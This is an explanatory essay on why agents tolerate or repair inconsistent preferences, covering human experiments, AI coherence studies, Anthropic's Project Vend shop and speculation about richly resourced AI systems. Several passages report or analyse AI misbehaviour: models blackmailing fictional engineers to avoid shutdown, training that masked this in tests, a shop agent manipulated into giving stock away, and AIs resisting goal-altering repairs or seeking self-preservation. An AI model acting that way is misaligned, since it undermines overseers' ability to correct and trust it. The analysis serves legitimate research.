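Repair also takes effort that could be used elsewhere. Bales points out that developers could instead improve an AI system's understanding of financial markets, which might protect it from more losses than coherent preferences would. In the formula, r should therefore be the return on the agent's best alternative project instead of the interest rate. If spending $1 million on fraud detection would save $200,000 a year, r is 20% and the threshold for repair rises from $50 million to $200 million.

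Removing inconsistencies can also take a lot of computation. Bales notes that maximising expected utility is intractable for an agent that distinguishes too many possible situations, but becomes manageable if the agent describes them more coarsely. An insurer could do this by treating all its customers as alike and charging each of them $100,000. Its prices would be consistent, but if the right premium is $80,000 for half of its customers and $120,000 for the other half, every price would be wrong.

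A company board faces a similar choice, because majority voting can produce cycles and the board could prevent them by letting the chair decide everything. Suppose each of three members has a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. The majority is then right 78% of the time, so the board would lose eight percentage points of accuracy by leaving the decision to the chair. If the three members ranked three options at random, the majority's preferences would form a cycle only about 6% of the time, and a cycle does harm only if it affects what the board does. On these figures, a board that wants good decisions should keep voting.

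Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that agents with limited time and mental capacity often face this kind of trade-off. One example is a buyer who chooses between automatic cars by price alone. This buyer is always consistent but will take a much less safe car to save a few dollars. A better rule is to ignore price differences below $1,000 and choose the safer car in those cases. But consider three cars:

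| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The buyer chooses A over B and B over C because the price difference in each pair is small and the safety difference is large. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so the buyer chooses C over A, and the better rule has produced a cycle.

A buyer who valued each star at $500 would avoid both problems and rank the cars A, C, B. Thorstad replies to such solutions that a limited agent often can't feasibly consider all the relevant information. The trade-off therefore involves effort as well as accuracy and coherence. A buyer can weigh two features this way but may need a shortcut to compare hundreds of options on dozens of features.

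Using several methods to make decisions can also cause inconsistency. Thorstad describes a shopper who chooses muesli over granola after careful thought and then buys it by habit, even as the boxes shrink and the price rises. Eventually the shopper thinks again and switches to granola, although neither product has changed since the week before. The choices in those two weeks conflict, but the shopper does better than someone who always picks muesli for its quality and never notices that it has become poor value.

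This matters for large agents because their decisions vary more in size. Thorstad notes that differences in stakes are a major reason for using different methods on similar problems. A bank might use a quick formula for loans below $50,000 and a committee for larger ones. It could refuse one company $49,000 and lend $51,000 to another just like it. Sending every application to the committee would remove this conflict but could cost more than the bank earns on small loans. Using the formula for every loan would be cheap and consistent, but the bank would make worse decisions about its largest loans.

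Thorstad's argument seems to conflict with the example of the rain forecaster, who could improve the score in any weather by making the two forecasts coherent. Thorstad accepts such results for beliefs considered on their own. The trade-off appears when an agent has to change how it forms beliefs, because a method that produces fewer contradictions may also produce worse judgments.

The forecaster, though, can keep the method and adjust the two numbers afterwards. Such repairs take little effort when the conflicting judgments are easy to find and compare, so the trade-off is probably most serious for judgments scattered across many people or years. Thorstad's examples show that coherence can reduce accuracy, but they don't measure how often it does.

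### How slack weakens the pressure

A rich organisation may leave an inconsistency in place even when removing it would be worth the effort. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that companies often leave conflicts between their goals unresolved and attend to one goal at a time. A company under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers may do one and then the other. Slack, or spare resources, makes this possible because the company doesn't have to meet all of its goals as efficiently as it could.

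For example, suppose a factory makes 100 machines every month while its sales department promises immediate delivery. Orders alternate between 80 and 120 a month. Keeping 20 spare machines lets the factory fill every order, and nobody has to decide whether steady production matters more than fast delivery. If each machine costs $1,000 and storage and financing cost 10% of that a year, the spare stock costs at most $2,000 a year. This is probably much cheaper than reorganising the factory, so tolerating the conflict may be the right decision.

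However, slack also hides losses. If the factory gradually needs 500 spare machines instead of 20, managers who see only that customers are satisfied may not notice that the conflict now costs up to $50,000 a year. Cyert and March also held that organisations look for solutions mainly when they have a problem, such as missing a profit target. A company with plenty of slack has fewer such problems, so it may start repairing its inconsistencies only after a bad year, when it can least afford to, even though the repairs would have saved money much earlier.

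Some conflicts between goals also come from outside the agent. Arkes and colleagues describe a doctor who explained the benefits and harms of the PSA test to a patient, who decided against it. The patient later died of prostate cancer, his family sued, and the doctor's training programme had to pay $1 million. The doctor then started recommending the test to every male patient, although he didn't think this was best for them.

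Arkes and colleagues use this case to argue that conflicting goals can make consistency impossible. That seems too strong, because a doctor could choose consistently by always weighing patients' health against the risk of being sued in the same way. The goals would still conflict, though, so the doctor couldn't fully achieve both.

### What higher stakes do to mistakes

The repair formula predicts that agents will make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus for a correct answer. They then answered two questions of another kind for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130, assigned at random. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

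The questions tested well-known errors of judgment. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but is also positive for 9.6% of healthy women. The laws of probability imply that a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure. Other questions tested whether an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates, whether they could find evidence that would disprove a rule, and whether they would reject an answer that seemed obvious but was wrong.

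Students who could win the larger bonus spent 39% longer on the questions, but their answers hardly improved. Enke and colleagues found a statistically reliable improvement only on the test with tempting wrong answers, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Even with more than a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the task. Beforehand, 68 researchers and students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% when the bonus rose from $1.30 to $130.

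Enke and colleagues suggest that the students lacked the right way of looking at the problems, and that extra effort did not easily provide it. Within each group, spending another minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering it correctly. Students were also about as confident with the small bonus as with the large one, and someone who doesn't realise they are making a mistake has little reason to look for help.

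In Zambia, by contrast, higher stakes made farmers more willing to trade the item they had received. The farmers only had to consider which item they preferred, so closer attention may have been enough, whereas the students needed a method that most of them didn't have. In the arbitrage experiments, each round showed people that their choices were losing money, feedback that was also missing in Nairobi.

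The Nairobi experiment suggests that wealth and high stakes don't automatically remove inconsistencies, but it is weaker evidence about large organisations. The students worked alone for about an hour, whereas a company with millions of dollars at stake can hire a statistician. The experiment also tested errors of judgment rather than cyclic preferences, and the two may respond differently to stakes.

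Presenting information differently can improve people's judgments more than raising the stakes does. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which 27 judges, law professors and other legal professionals read case files with DNA evidence. Only 13% correctly estimated the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA when the files gave the evidence as conditional probabilities, compared with 68% when the files gave the same evidence as numbers of people. Changing how it writes its reports would be a very easy fix for an organisation that knows about this problem.

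## What measurements of AI systems show

Researchers can ask an AI system the same question thousands of times, in different orders and wordings, which would exhaust a person. Studies so far have varied the size of the model, how much it reasons and how long its tasks are, but not its wealth. Their results therefore bear on the waste rate s, and on the total cost only through s. Even for s the evidence is indirect, because most of these studies count inconsistent choices without measuring what each one would cost.

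### Fitting one set of values to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 510, then looked for a set of utilities, one number per outcome, that would reproduce the choices apart from random noise. The choices of more capable models fitted such a set better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop more coherent values as they become more capable, which would mean that their waste rates fall.

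But a good fit to a fixed list of choices is fairly easy to get. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that a better test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making 100 seven-step "ladders". If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. A model that prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A has cyclic preferences like the academic's.

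Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of every ladder with 30 other statements, 20 times each, which took about 420,000 questions. For each ladder and statement, they checked whether the model chose the ladder's option at least as often at each step as at the step below. The share of cases that passed, which they call "strict monotonicity", averaged 59.5% across 16 model set-ups. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%.

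When the models had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they had not simply misunderstood the ladders.

The table gives strict monotonicity for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. The three GPT-5.4 models are listed from smallest to largest.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
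| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score of every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Scores did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 model did best with and without reasoning, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 60.0%, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make them more coherent, but they did not test this.

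Strict monotonicity is a harsh measure in that a model fails a whole ladder if it chooses, say, the fourth step in 10 of 20 trials and the fifth in 9. Each ladder has six pairs of adjacent steps, so if reversals were independent, an average pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about one pair in twelve was reversed.

The test is also lenient because a model passes if it chooses the other statement every time. A model might do this because it holds a firm view or because it fails to respond to the differences between steps. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, only 58.0% of cases showed a statistically detectable trend, so at least 22% of cases passed without one.

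A study of trade-offs that affect the model itself is similarly ambiguous. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) let models pick 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points, but attached a penalty to picking 3, such as less computing power or deletion. They varied the penalty's severity from 0 to 10. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and scenario showed a meaningful and coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none. But a model that always picks 3 isn't violating any rule of coherence. Its choices may depend only on the points, or it may treat the penalty as fictional.

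### Cycles that noise does not explain

If a model's inconsistencies were random noise around one ranking, an AI system could remove most of them by asking itself each question several times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill.

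Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices reflect a single ranking plus the kind of noise researchers usually assume, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because A is further above C than B is. In nearly every case, the models fell short of this standard by more than noise could explain. They still did when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

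Breaking this standard does not always produce a cycle. A model that chose A over C 75% of the time would break it but would still favour A over B, B over C and A over C. Some models did have cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

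Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent, and that the cycles come from adding up answers based on different rankings. Goldstein uses the same mechanism to argue that language models are open to money pumps. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But the evidence for distinct rankings is indirect. Noise that affects several items together could produce the same pattern, and nobody has yet identified the rankings inside a model.

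The number of rankings varied greatly between models and subjects. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas but about three for jokes, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters needed about five for the moral dilemmas. Some of the rankings were just factual confusion. The DeepSeek model put Denver third in one of its rankings of 50 American cities by population and 41st in another. Looking up the facts can remove a cycle like that, but not one that comes from conflicting moral views.

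### Choices about money

Models do better on simple financial choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. When one investment had a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857 for transitivity and the other 11 scored at least 0.957.

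The same models were sensitive to things that should not matter. When the two options were identical, most of them strongly favoured one position. This is harmless when both options are the same investment, but it can tip the decision when two options are nearly equally good. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. On this test, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

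An agent loses little if irrelevant details affect only its close decisions, because the two options are then worth almost the same to it. It loses more if someone else controls those details. A seller who knows that a model favours the first option can always list the most profitable product first, and can make that product worse for the buyer until the model would no longer choose it even in first place.

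Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, come closest to measuring inconsistency in monetary terms. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for valuations in two ways. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $500 for one flight and $560 for another. Those answers imply that if both flights cost $400, the price of the second could rise by $60 before the traveller stopped preferring it. Ford and colleagues also asked directly how much that price could rise, and checked whether the two methods agreed.

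The models' answers were often inconsistent. Even with the set of values that best fitted each model's answers, the typical mismatch was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different design, so the gap between these ranges doesn't show that models are worse at valuing hotels. The two ways of asking clearly led to opposite choices in 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, 6 out of 48.

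These mismatches don't measure how much value is wasted. If a model picks the same flight either way, the traveller loses nothing, and if the choice flips, the loss is only the difference in value between the flights. But an agent that bought at one of its valuations and sold at the other could lose the whole mismatch on every trade. The test also treats a dollar as worth the same however much the traveller has already spent, so a model that took tight budgets into account could fail it without being incoherent.

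### Why the tests disagree

Most of these results are compatible because the tests use different standards. If only one step in twelve goes the wrong way, a single set of utilities will still predict most choices. Mazeika and colleagues could therefore find increasingly good fits even if a large share of ladders contained at least one reversal. The fit can also improve with model size while the number of perfect ladders does not rise.

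Consistency also depends on the subject of the choice. The models seem to weigh the two numbers in an investment choice in a stable way, but their choices about values are less settled. Among models with reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training texts.

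The studies also differ in how much inconsistency the researchers removed before measuring it. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of investments in both orders and combined the results, so the effect of position largely cancelled out before they looked for cycles. This is the right way to find out what a model prefers. But a customer who asks once gets an answer that includes the effect of position, and an exploiter can choose the order, wording and form of the question. Scores that average out these effects therefore understate how easily a model can be exploited.

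These measurements do not show how well a model's test answers predict its behaviour elsewhere. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured models' preferences with 15 standard tests and then had them play three games in which their own gain conflicted with that of others or with the environment. The test results did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although behaviour in one game helped to predict behaviour in another. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that people's consistency in an experiment did not predict their consistency in the supermarket.

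### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

When a task has a right answer, we can ask whether a model keeps making the same mistake or makes a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a test:

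$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

Suppose a model's code for a programming task scores 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. Error-incoherence is then the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a check the model failed. It is zero if the model always fails the same checks.

A model can make fewer errors while a larger share of its error comes from inconsistency. Suppose a small model passes a check in 10% of its attempts and a large one passes it in 90%. The error falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but error-incoherence rises from 10% to 90%. The variance is 0.09 for both models, so the large model's attempts vary as much as the small model's. The large model is still better for its owner, despite its higher error-incoherence.

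A rise in error-incoherence does not necessarily mean that inconsistency is causing more loss. The average loss from small errors is k(μ² + σ²), where the consistent error μ adds kμ² and inconsistency adds kσ². Error-incoherence is σ² as a share of μ² + σ². This share can rise because σ² has grown, which increases the loss from inconsistency, or because μ has shrunk, which does not.

The measure also misses the kind of incoherence that money pumps exploit. The academic makes the same three trades every time, so their behaviour has no variance.

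### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system should behave. In most cases the models attempted each question at least 30 times.

The models' error-incoherence rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about hard questions, so this could just mean that hard questions produce inconsistent mistakes. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but a larger share of their error was inconsistent.

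Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the incoherence, though. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong may just take longer to reach an answer. This would also explain why reasoning made most models more coherent in the ladder tests, where Ajayi and colleagues controlled whether the models used it.

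On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence, so the mistakes they still made were mostly ones they would repeat. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Accuracy still improved fastest on the hardest questions. Both bias and variance fell with size there, but bias fell faster.

Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from an artificial task, in which they trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent. They learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

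### The "hot mess" hypothesis

The study's title comes from a hypothesis that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, proposed in 2023. He suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. If he is right, a very capable AI system would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

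Sohl-Dickstein supported this with a survey. One group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey is weak evidence about waste rates. An ant does only a few things, so its behaviour is easy to summarise, while a large company does thousands of things for many different reasons. The company could make each decision more efficiently than the ant and still look less coherent. The survey results may therefore reflect differences in reach.

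The experiments only partly support the hypothesis, because larger models were more coherent on easy questions, and tasks that are hard for today's models may be easy for later ones. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which the models had been trained towards roughly the right goal. They note that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias could come to account for most of its errors as it becomes more capable. A study of tasks with agreed right answers can't show how often that will happen.

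### Averaging several attempts

An AI system can reduce variance by averaging several attempts. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on the science questions, averaging up to 32 attempts. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and bias did not change. If bias and variance each account for half of a model's error, averaging 32 attempts reduces variance's share of the error from 50% to 3% and the total error by almost half.

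Averaging several attempts is more worthwhile when more is at stake. Suppose inconsistency costs $100 per decision if the model makes one attempt, and each attempt costs $1. The best number of attempts is ten, which reduces the loss to $10 and costs $10, for a total of $20. If the stakes are a hundred times larger, the best number is 100 and the total is $200. The total grows only tenfold when the stakes grow a hundredfold, so if stakes grow in proportion to wealth, the loss exponent β is ½.

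Averaging over attempts only works for decisions that the system can make repeatedly before it acts. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't reset the world and try again, so the variation in its actions tends to build up over a long task. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that all the attempts share.

### An AI shopkeeper

A shop that Anthropic set up in its San Francisco office in 2025 shows how inconsistency can cost an AI agent money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran the shop for about a month. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped run the experiment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, with instructions to make a profit.

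Claudius lost money. It offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although almost all of its customers worked there. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave some items away, and didn't accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online.

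The discounts are the clearest case of incoherence, because Claudius followed two contradictory policies while its goal and the facts it had stayed the same. The cubes are a more doubtful case, because Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes would cost, and a coherent shopkeeper who didn't know the cost could have made the same loss.

In the arbitrage experiments, most people stopped reversing their preferences after a few losing rounds, but Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. Employees also exploited it often because they enjoyed tricking it, even though the amounts were too small to be worth a professional's time.

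A later report with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare, even though the business had expanded to New York and London.

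Anthropic considers the compulsory procedures one of the most effective changes. But it also changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and employees were growing tired of asking for discounts, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Anthropic tried to control an AI agent by appointing a second one as chief executive, with the power to approve or refuse financial decisions, but this worked badly. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. A second copy of a model is likely to repeat the first copy's consistent mistakes, though it can catch random ones.

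The improved shop was still easy to manipulate. One employee almost got it to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, which is illegal in the United States, and others tried to buy gold bars for less than they were worth. When Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). This was mostly persuasion and deception, which Bales argues coherent preferences can't prevent.

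Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses, with mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm that started well, while Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. A shop's profits depend heavily on its location and what people want to buy, so neither case is much evidence about the agent's coherence.

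### Whether training can make models consistent

Developers could try to train inconsistencies away. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices between investments then closely matched that attitude. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders in training, to reward models for consistent answers.

However, such training may work only in situations like those used in training. For example, a model could become consistent about investments but remain inconsistent about hotels.

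A related problem appeared in tests where models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, training on similar scenarios stopped the blackmail in those tests but did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits, so a good test score no longer meant that a model would behave well elsewhere. The same could happen to tests of coherence if developers trained models to pass them.

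Other kinds of training seem to carry over better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. They did not measure whether the model's preferences became more consistent.

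## What follows for AI systems with very large resources

The AI systems that researchers have tested are inconsistent in many ways, but they own almost nothing. Researchers can only predict whether a system with billions of dollars would be as inconsistent, and writers on AI disagree about how strongly its losses would push it to become coherent.

### How coherent advanced AI might become

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AI systems will try to act roughly like the rational agents of economic theory. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, he explains that rivals push an agent to correct only the flaws they are currently exploiting. A system that can examine and rewrite itself would also look for flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and would remove them all unless this took too many resources. He adds that circular preferences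 use up time and energy even if nobody exploits them.

*AI prediction case study 5* offers humans as a counterexample, because people don't maximise expected utility and seldom try to become more rational. But people can't rewrite their own brains, so they are weak evidence about systems that can edit their own code.

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in such agents. He argues that if people can predict a mistake, a more capable system can too, and that any mistake serious enough for people to notice is worth fixing. He allows for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that do no harm. He also accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation. For example, a system might think a theorem unlikely when asked about it alone, but more likely when also asked about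 a lemma that helps to prove it.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes a "coherence force" that pushes agents towards coherence but may often be too weak to matter. For the force to change an agent, the agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, want to avoid the loss, and be able to alter its own preferences. Large resources help with the first two conditions, because they let the agent search for inconsistencies and usually raise the amount at stake, but they don't make the agent want to change.

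Bales expects AI systems to be approximately coherent, mainly in common situations and where exploitation is likely. A system operating among humans might need protection only against tricks humans can carry out. He also points out that we can't predict a coherent system's behaviour without knowing its goals, because any behaviour, even an apparent cycle, fits some set of goals.

Some sceptics ask who could money-pump a superintelligence. That depends on who else is around, so it helps to consider an AI system in three situations.

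### An AI that spends a public budget

Suppose a government lets an AI system spend $10 billion a year on health care while human auditors check its decisions. Many suppliers would have a reason to look for its inconsistencies. If a trick costs $50,000 to set up and extracts 0.5% of trade, as in the earlier example, a supplier needs just over $10 million in sales, or 0.1% of the budget, to profit from it. Auditors can compare invoices and ban dishonest suppliers, so they would probably stop most of these tricks eventually.

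Waste is harder for auditors to find. Suppose the AI pays $200,000 per year of life saved in one programme and refuses to pay $20,000 in another. Each decision may look reasonable on its own. If the auditors check a random 1% of decisions, the chance that they see both decisions in any particular conflicting pair is about 1 in 10,000. They would find far more conflicts if the AI had to record its estimated cost per year of life saved for every decision, including the programmes it rejected.

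If incoherence makes an AI waste 1% of a $10 billion annual budget, $100 million is lost each year. At an interest rate of 5%, permanently fixing the incoherence would be worth up to $2 billion. But the AI doesn't own the money, so it has a reason to help with the fix only if its developers have trained it to care about the results.

These losses don't compound in the AI's accounts because the government provides a new budget every year, but the harm to patients is permanent. The value of a lost dollar depends on what the health service could have done with it. As long as people are waiting for cheap treatments, γ is close to 0 and each lost dollar does as much harm in a budget of $10 billion as in one of $10 million.

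### An AI among rivals of similar ability

Now suppose the AI invests $10 billion of its own and competes with other AI investors. Those other systems could money-pump it, which easily answers the sceptics' question. They can search for inconsistencies faster and more cheaply than people. If an exploiter's fixed cost falls from $50,000 to $500, it needs only $100,000 of trade, instead of $10 million, to make a profit. Several exploiters may undercut one another, as in Laibson and Yariv's competitive markets, but the AI's own waste would remain.

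Compounding matters most in this situation, because a small difference in waste can slowly determine who owns what. Only the difference matters, so if every investor loses 1% of its wealth a year to incoherence, nobody falls behind. If the AI loses 1% a year and its best rival loses 0.9%, the AI's wealth relative to that rival takes almost 700 years to halve. If the AI traded so fast that these losses were daily instead of yearly, the same decline would take less than two years.

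An AI that spends too much on fixing its inconsistencies can also fall behind its rivals. An investor that spends 2% of its wealth every year to prevent a 1% loss will end up poorer than one that accepts the loss. Competition favours systems that fix only the inconsistencies that cause large losses, which is close to what Bales expects.

The curvature of the utility function protects an AI with very large resources less than it protects a rich person. With γ at 2, the AI would hardly care about losing $100 million of spending money, but it might care a great deal if the loss helped a rival outbid it for the only available supply of chips or electricity.

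### An AI with no rival

Finally, suppose one AI system controls so much that nobody can profit at its expense. The sceptics are right that nobody can exploit it, but its incoherence still wastes resources, as the shopper's did without an arbitrageur. Even if the system buys nothing, energy, materials and time still limit what it can do.

Suppose an AI system prefers to keep its machines at site A rather than B, at B rather than C, and at C rather than A. Each move takes 0.1% of its yearly energy. If it moves the machines to the site it prefers once a month, after a year they are back where they started, and it has used 1.2% of its yearly energy with no gain to anyone.

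Waste of this kind may only delay the AI while its resources are growing. If they grow by 5% a year, they increase a thousandfold in about 142 years. If it also loses 1% a year, the same increase takes about 178 years. But once the AI has acquired everything within reach, growth can no longer make up for the losses. If it wastes 1% of a fixed stock every year, it has lost half of it after 69 years. It also has nobody to rescue it from a mistake it can't reverse.

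An AI with no rivals might repair fewer of its inconsistencies than one with many. In the arbitrage experiments, people corrected themselves after someone took their money, but no one could exploit this AI that way. Like a company with ample spare resources, it could leave conflicts unresolved for a long time. Omohundro would reply that it doesn't need to be exploited first because it can examine itself. Whether it does so depends largely on its goal.

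An AI whose goal is to keep one city supplied with electricity may have far more resources than it can use, in which case wasting 1% of them doesn't set back its goal. An AI that spends everything on vaccines has a larger goal, but it can also run out of things to do. If it had $10 trillion and wasted 1%, it would lose $100 billion, enough for about 33 billion doses at $3 each, or about four for every person on Earth. So γ would probably have risen well above 0 by the time it had that much money.

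Bales gives the example of an AI with a goal it can never complete, because it gains one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, at any time and in any place. If it has the resources to win a billion games and wastes 1% of them, it loses 10 million wins. If it has the resources to win a trillion, wasting the same share means losing 10 billion wins, which is a thousand times worse by its own standards.

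It would also gain a thousand times more from removing the waste. Systems whose goals are never satisfied therefore have the strongest reason to become coherent as they grow. These systems also worry safety researchers most, because such goals give a system a reason to keep acquiring resources and to avoid shutdown.

### What many copies change

An AI system with large resources would probably act through many copies of itself, and copies of one model share its systematic errors. Suppose a model pays $10 more on an insurance claim when the customer lists the most expensive item first. Human assessors might have different habits that partly offset one another. If a million copies each handle one claim and half the customers list their items that way, the copies pay an extra $5 million. Random errors of about $100 per claim would mostly cancel out, changing the total by only about $100,000.

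Copies can also behave differently because they received different instructions or because their answers are partly random. They may then undo one another's work. AI Impacts describes a company that goes through three chief executives with different views, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next.

Suppose copies take turns to manage a warehouse. A fraction p of them want to keep a pallet at the front, the others want it at the back, and each move costs $1. The chance that a copy reverses what the previous one wanted is

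$$2p(1-p)$$

If the copies are evenly divided, they make about 500,000 moves in a million turns and spend $500,000. If 90% of them agree, they spend $180,000, and if 99% agree, about $20,000. This could happen even if each copy were perfectly coherent. Omohundro notes that when a whole system is irrational, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each rational. A rule making the first copy's decision final would end the moves, even if that copy chose the worse place.

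Even copies with the same goal may not fully trust one another. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that each copy would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others', so it would still want to preserve itself. Copies might then spend resources guarding against one another.

### Why software may be easier to repair

A company has to train every one of its 10,000 employees to make them consistent. At $1,000 each, this costs $10 million, and the company has to train their replacements too. If developers can retrain an AI model for $1 million, they fix all of its copies at once, at $1 per copy for a million copies. They can also try the change on one copy first and restore the old version if it causes problems. The repair threshold could therefore be much lower for an AI system than for an organisation of people, if the training also works in situations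 it didn't cover.

A system might still resist the change. Omohundro expects AI systems to be very careful about modifying themselves, because a change that slightly altered their goals could make them act against their present goals from then on. Suppose a repair would let an AI achieve 1% more but has a probability p of corrupting its goals, in which case it would achieve nothing that it now values. If it cares about the average result, the repair is worthwhile only if

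$$(1-p)\times 1.01>1$$

This requires p to be below about 1%. The AI's wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so a rich system has as much reason for caution as a poor one. But a rich system can run more tests, which may lower p.

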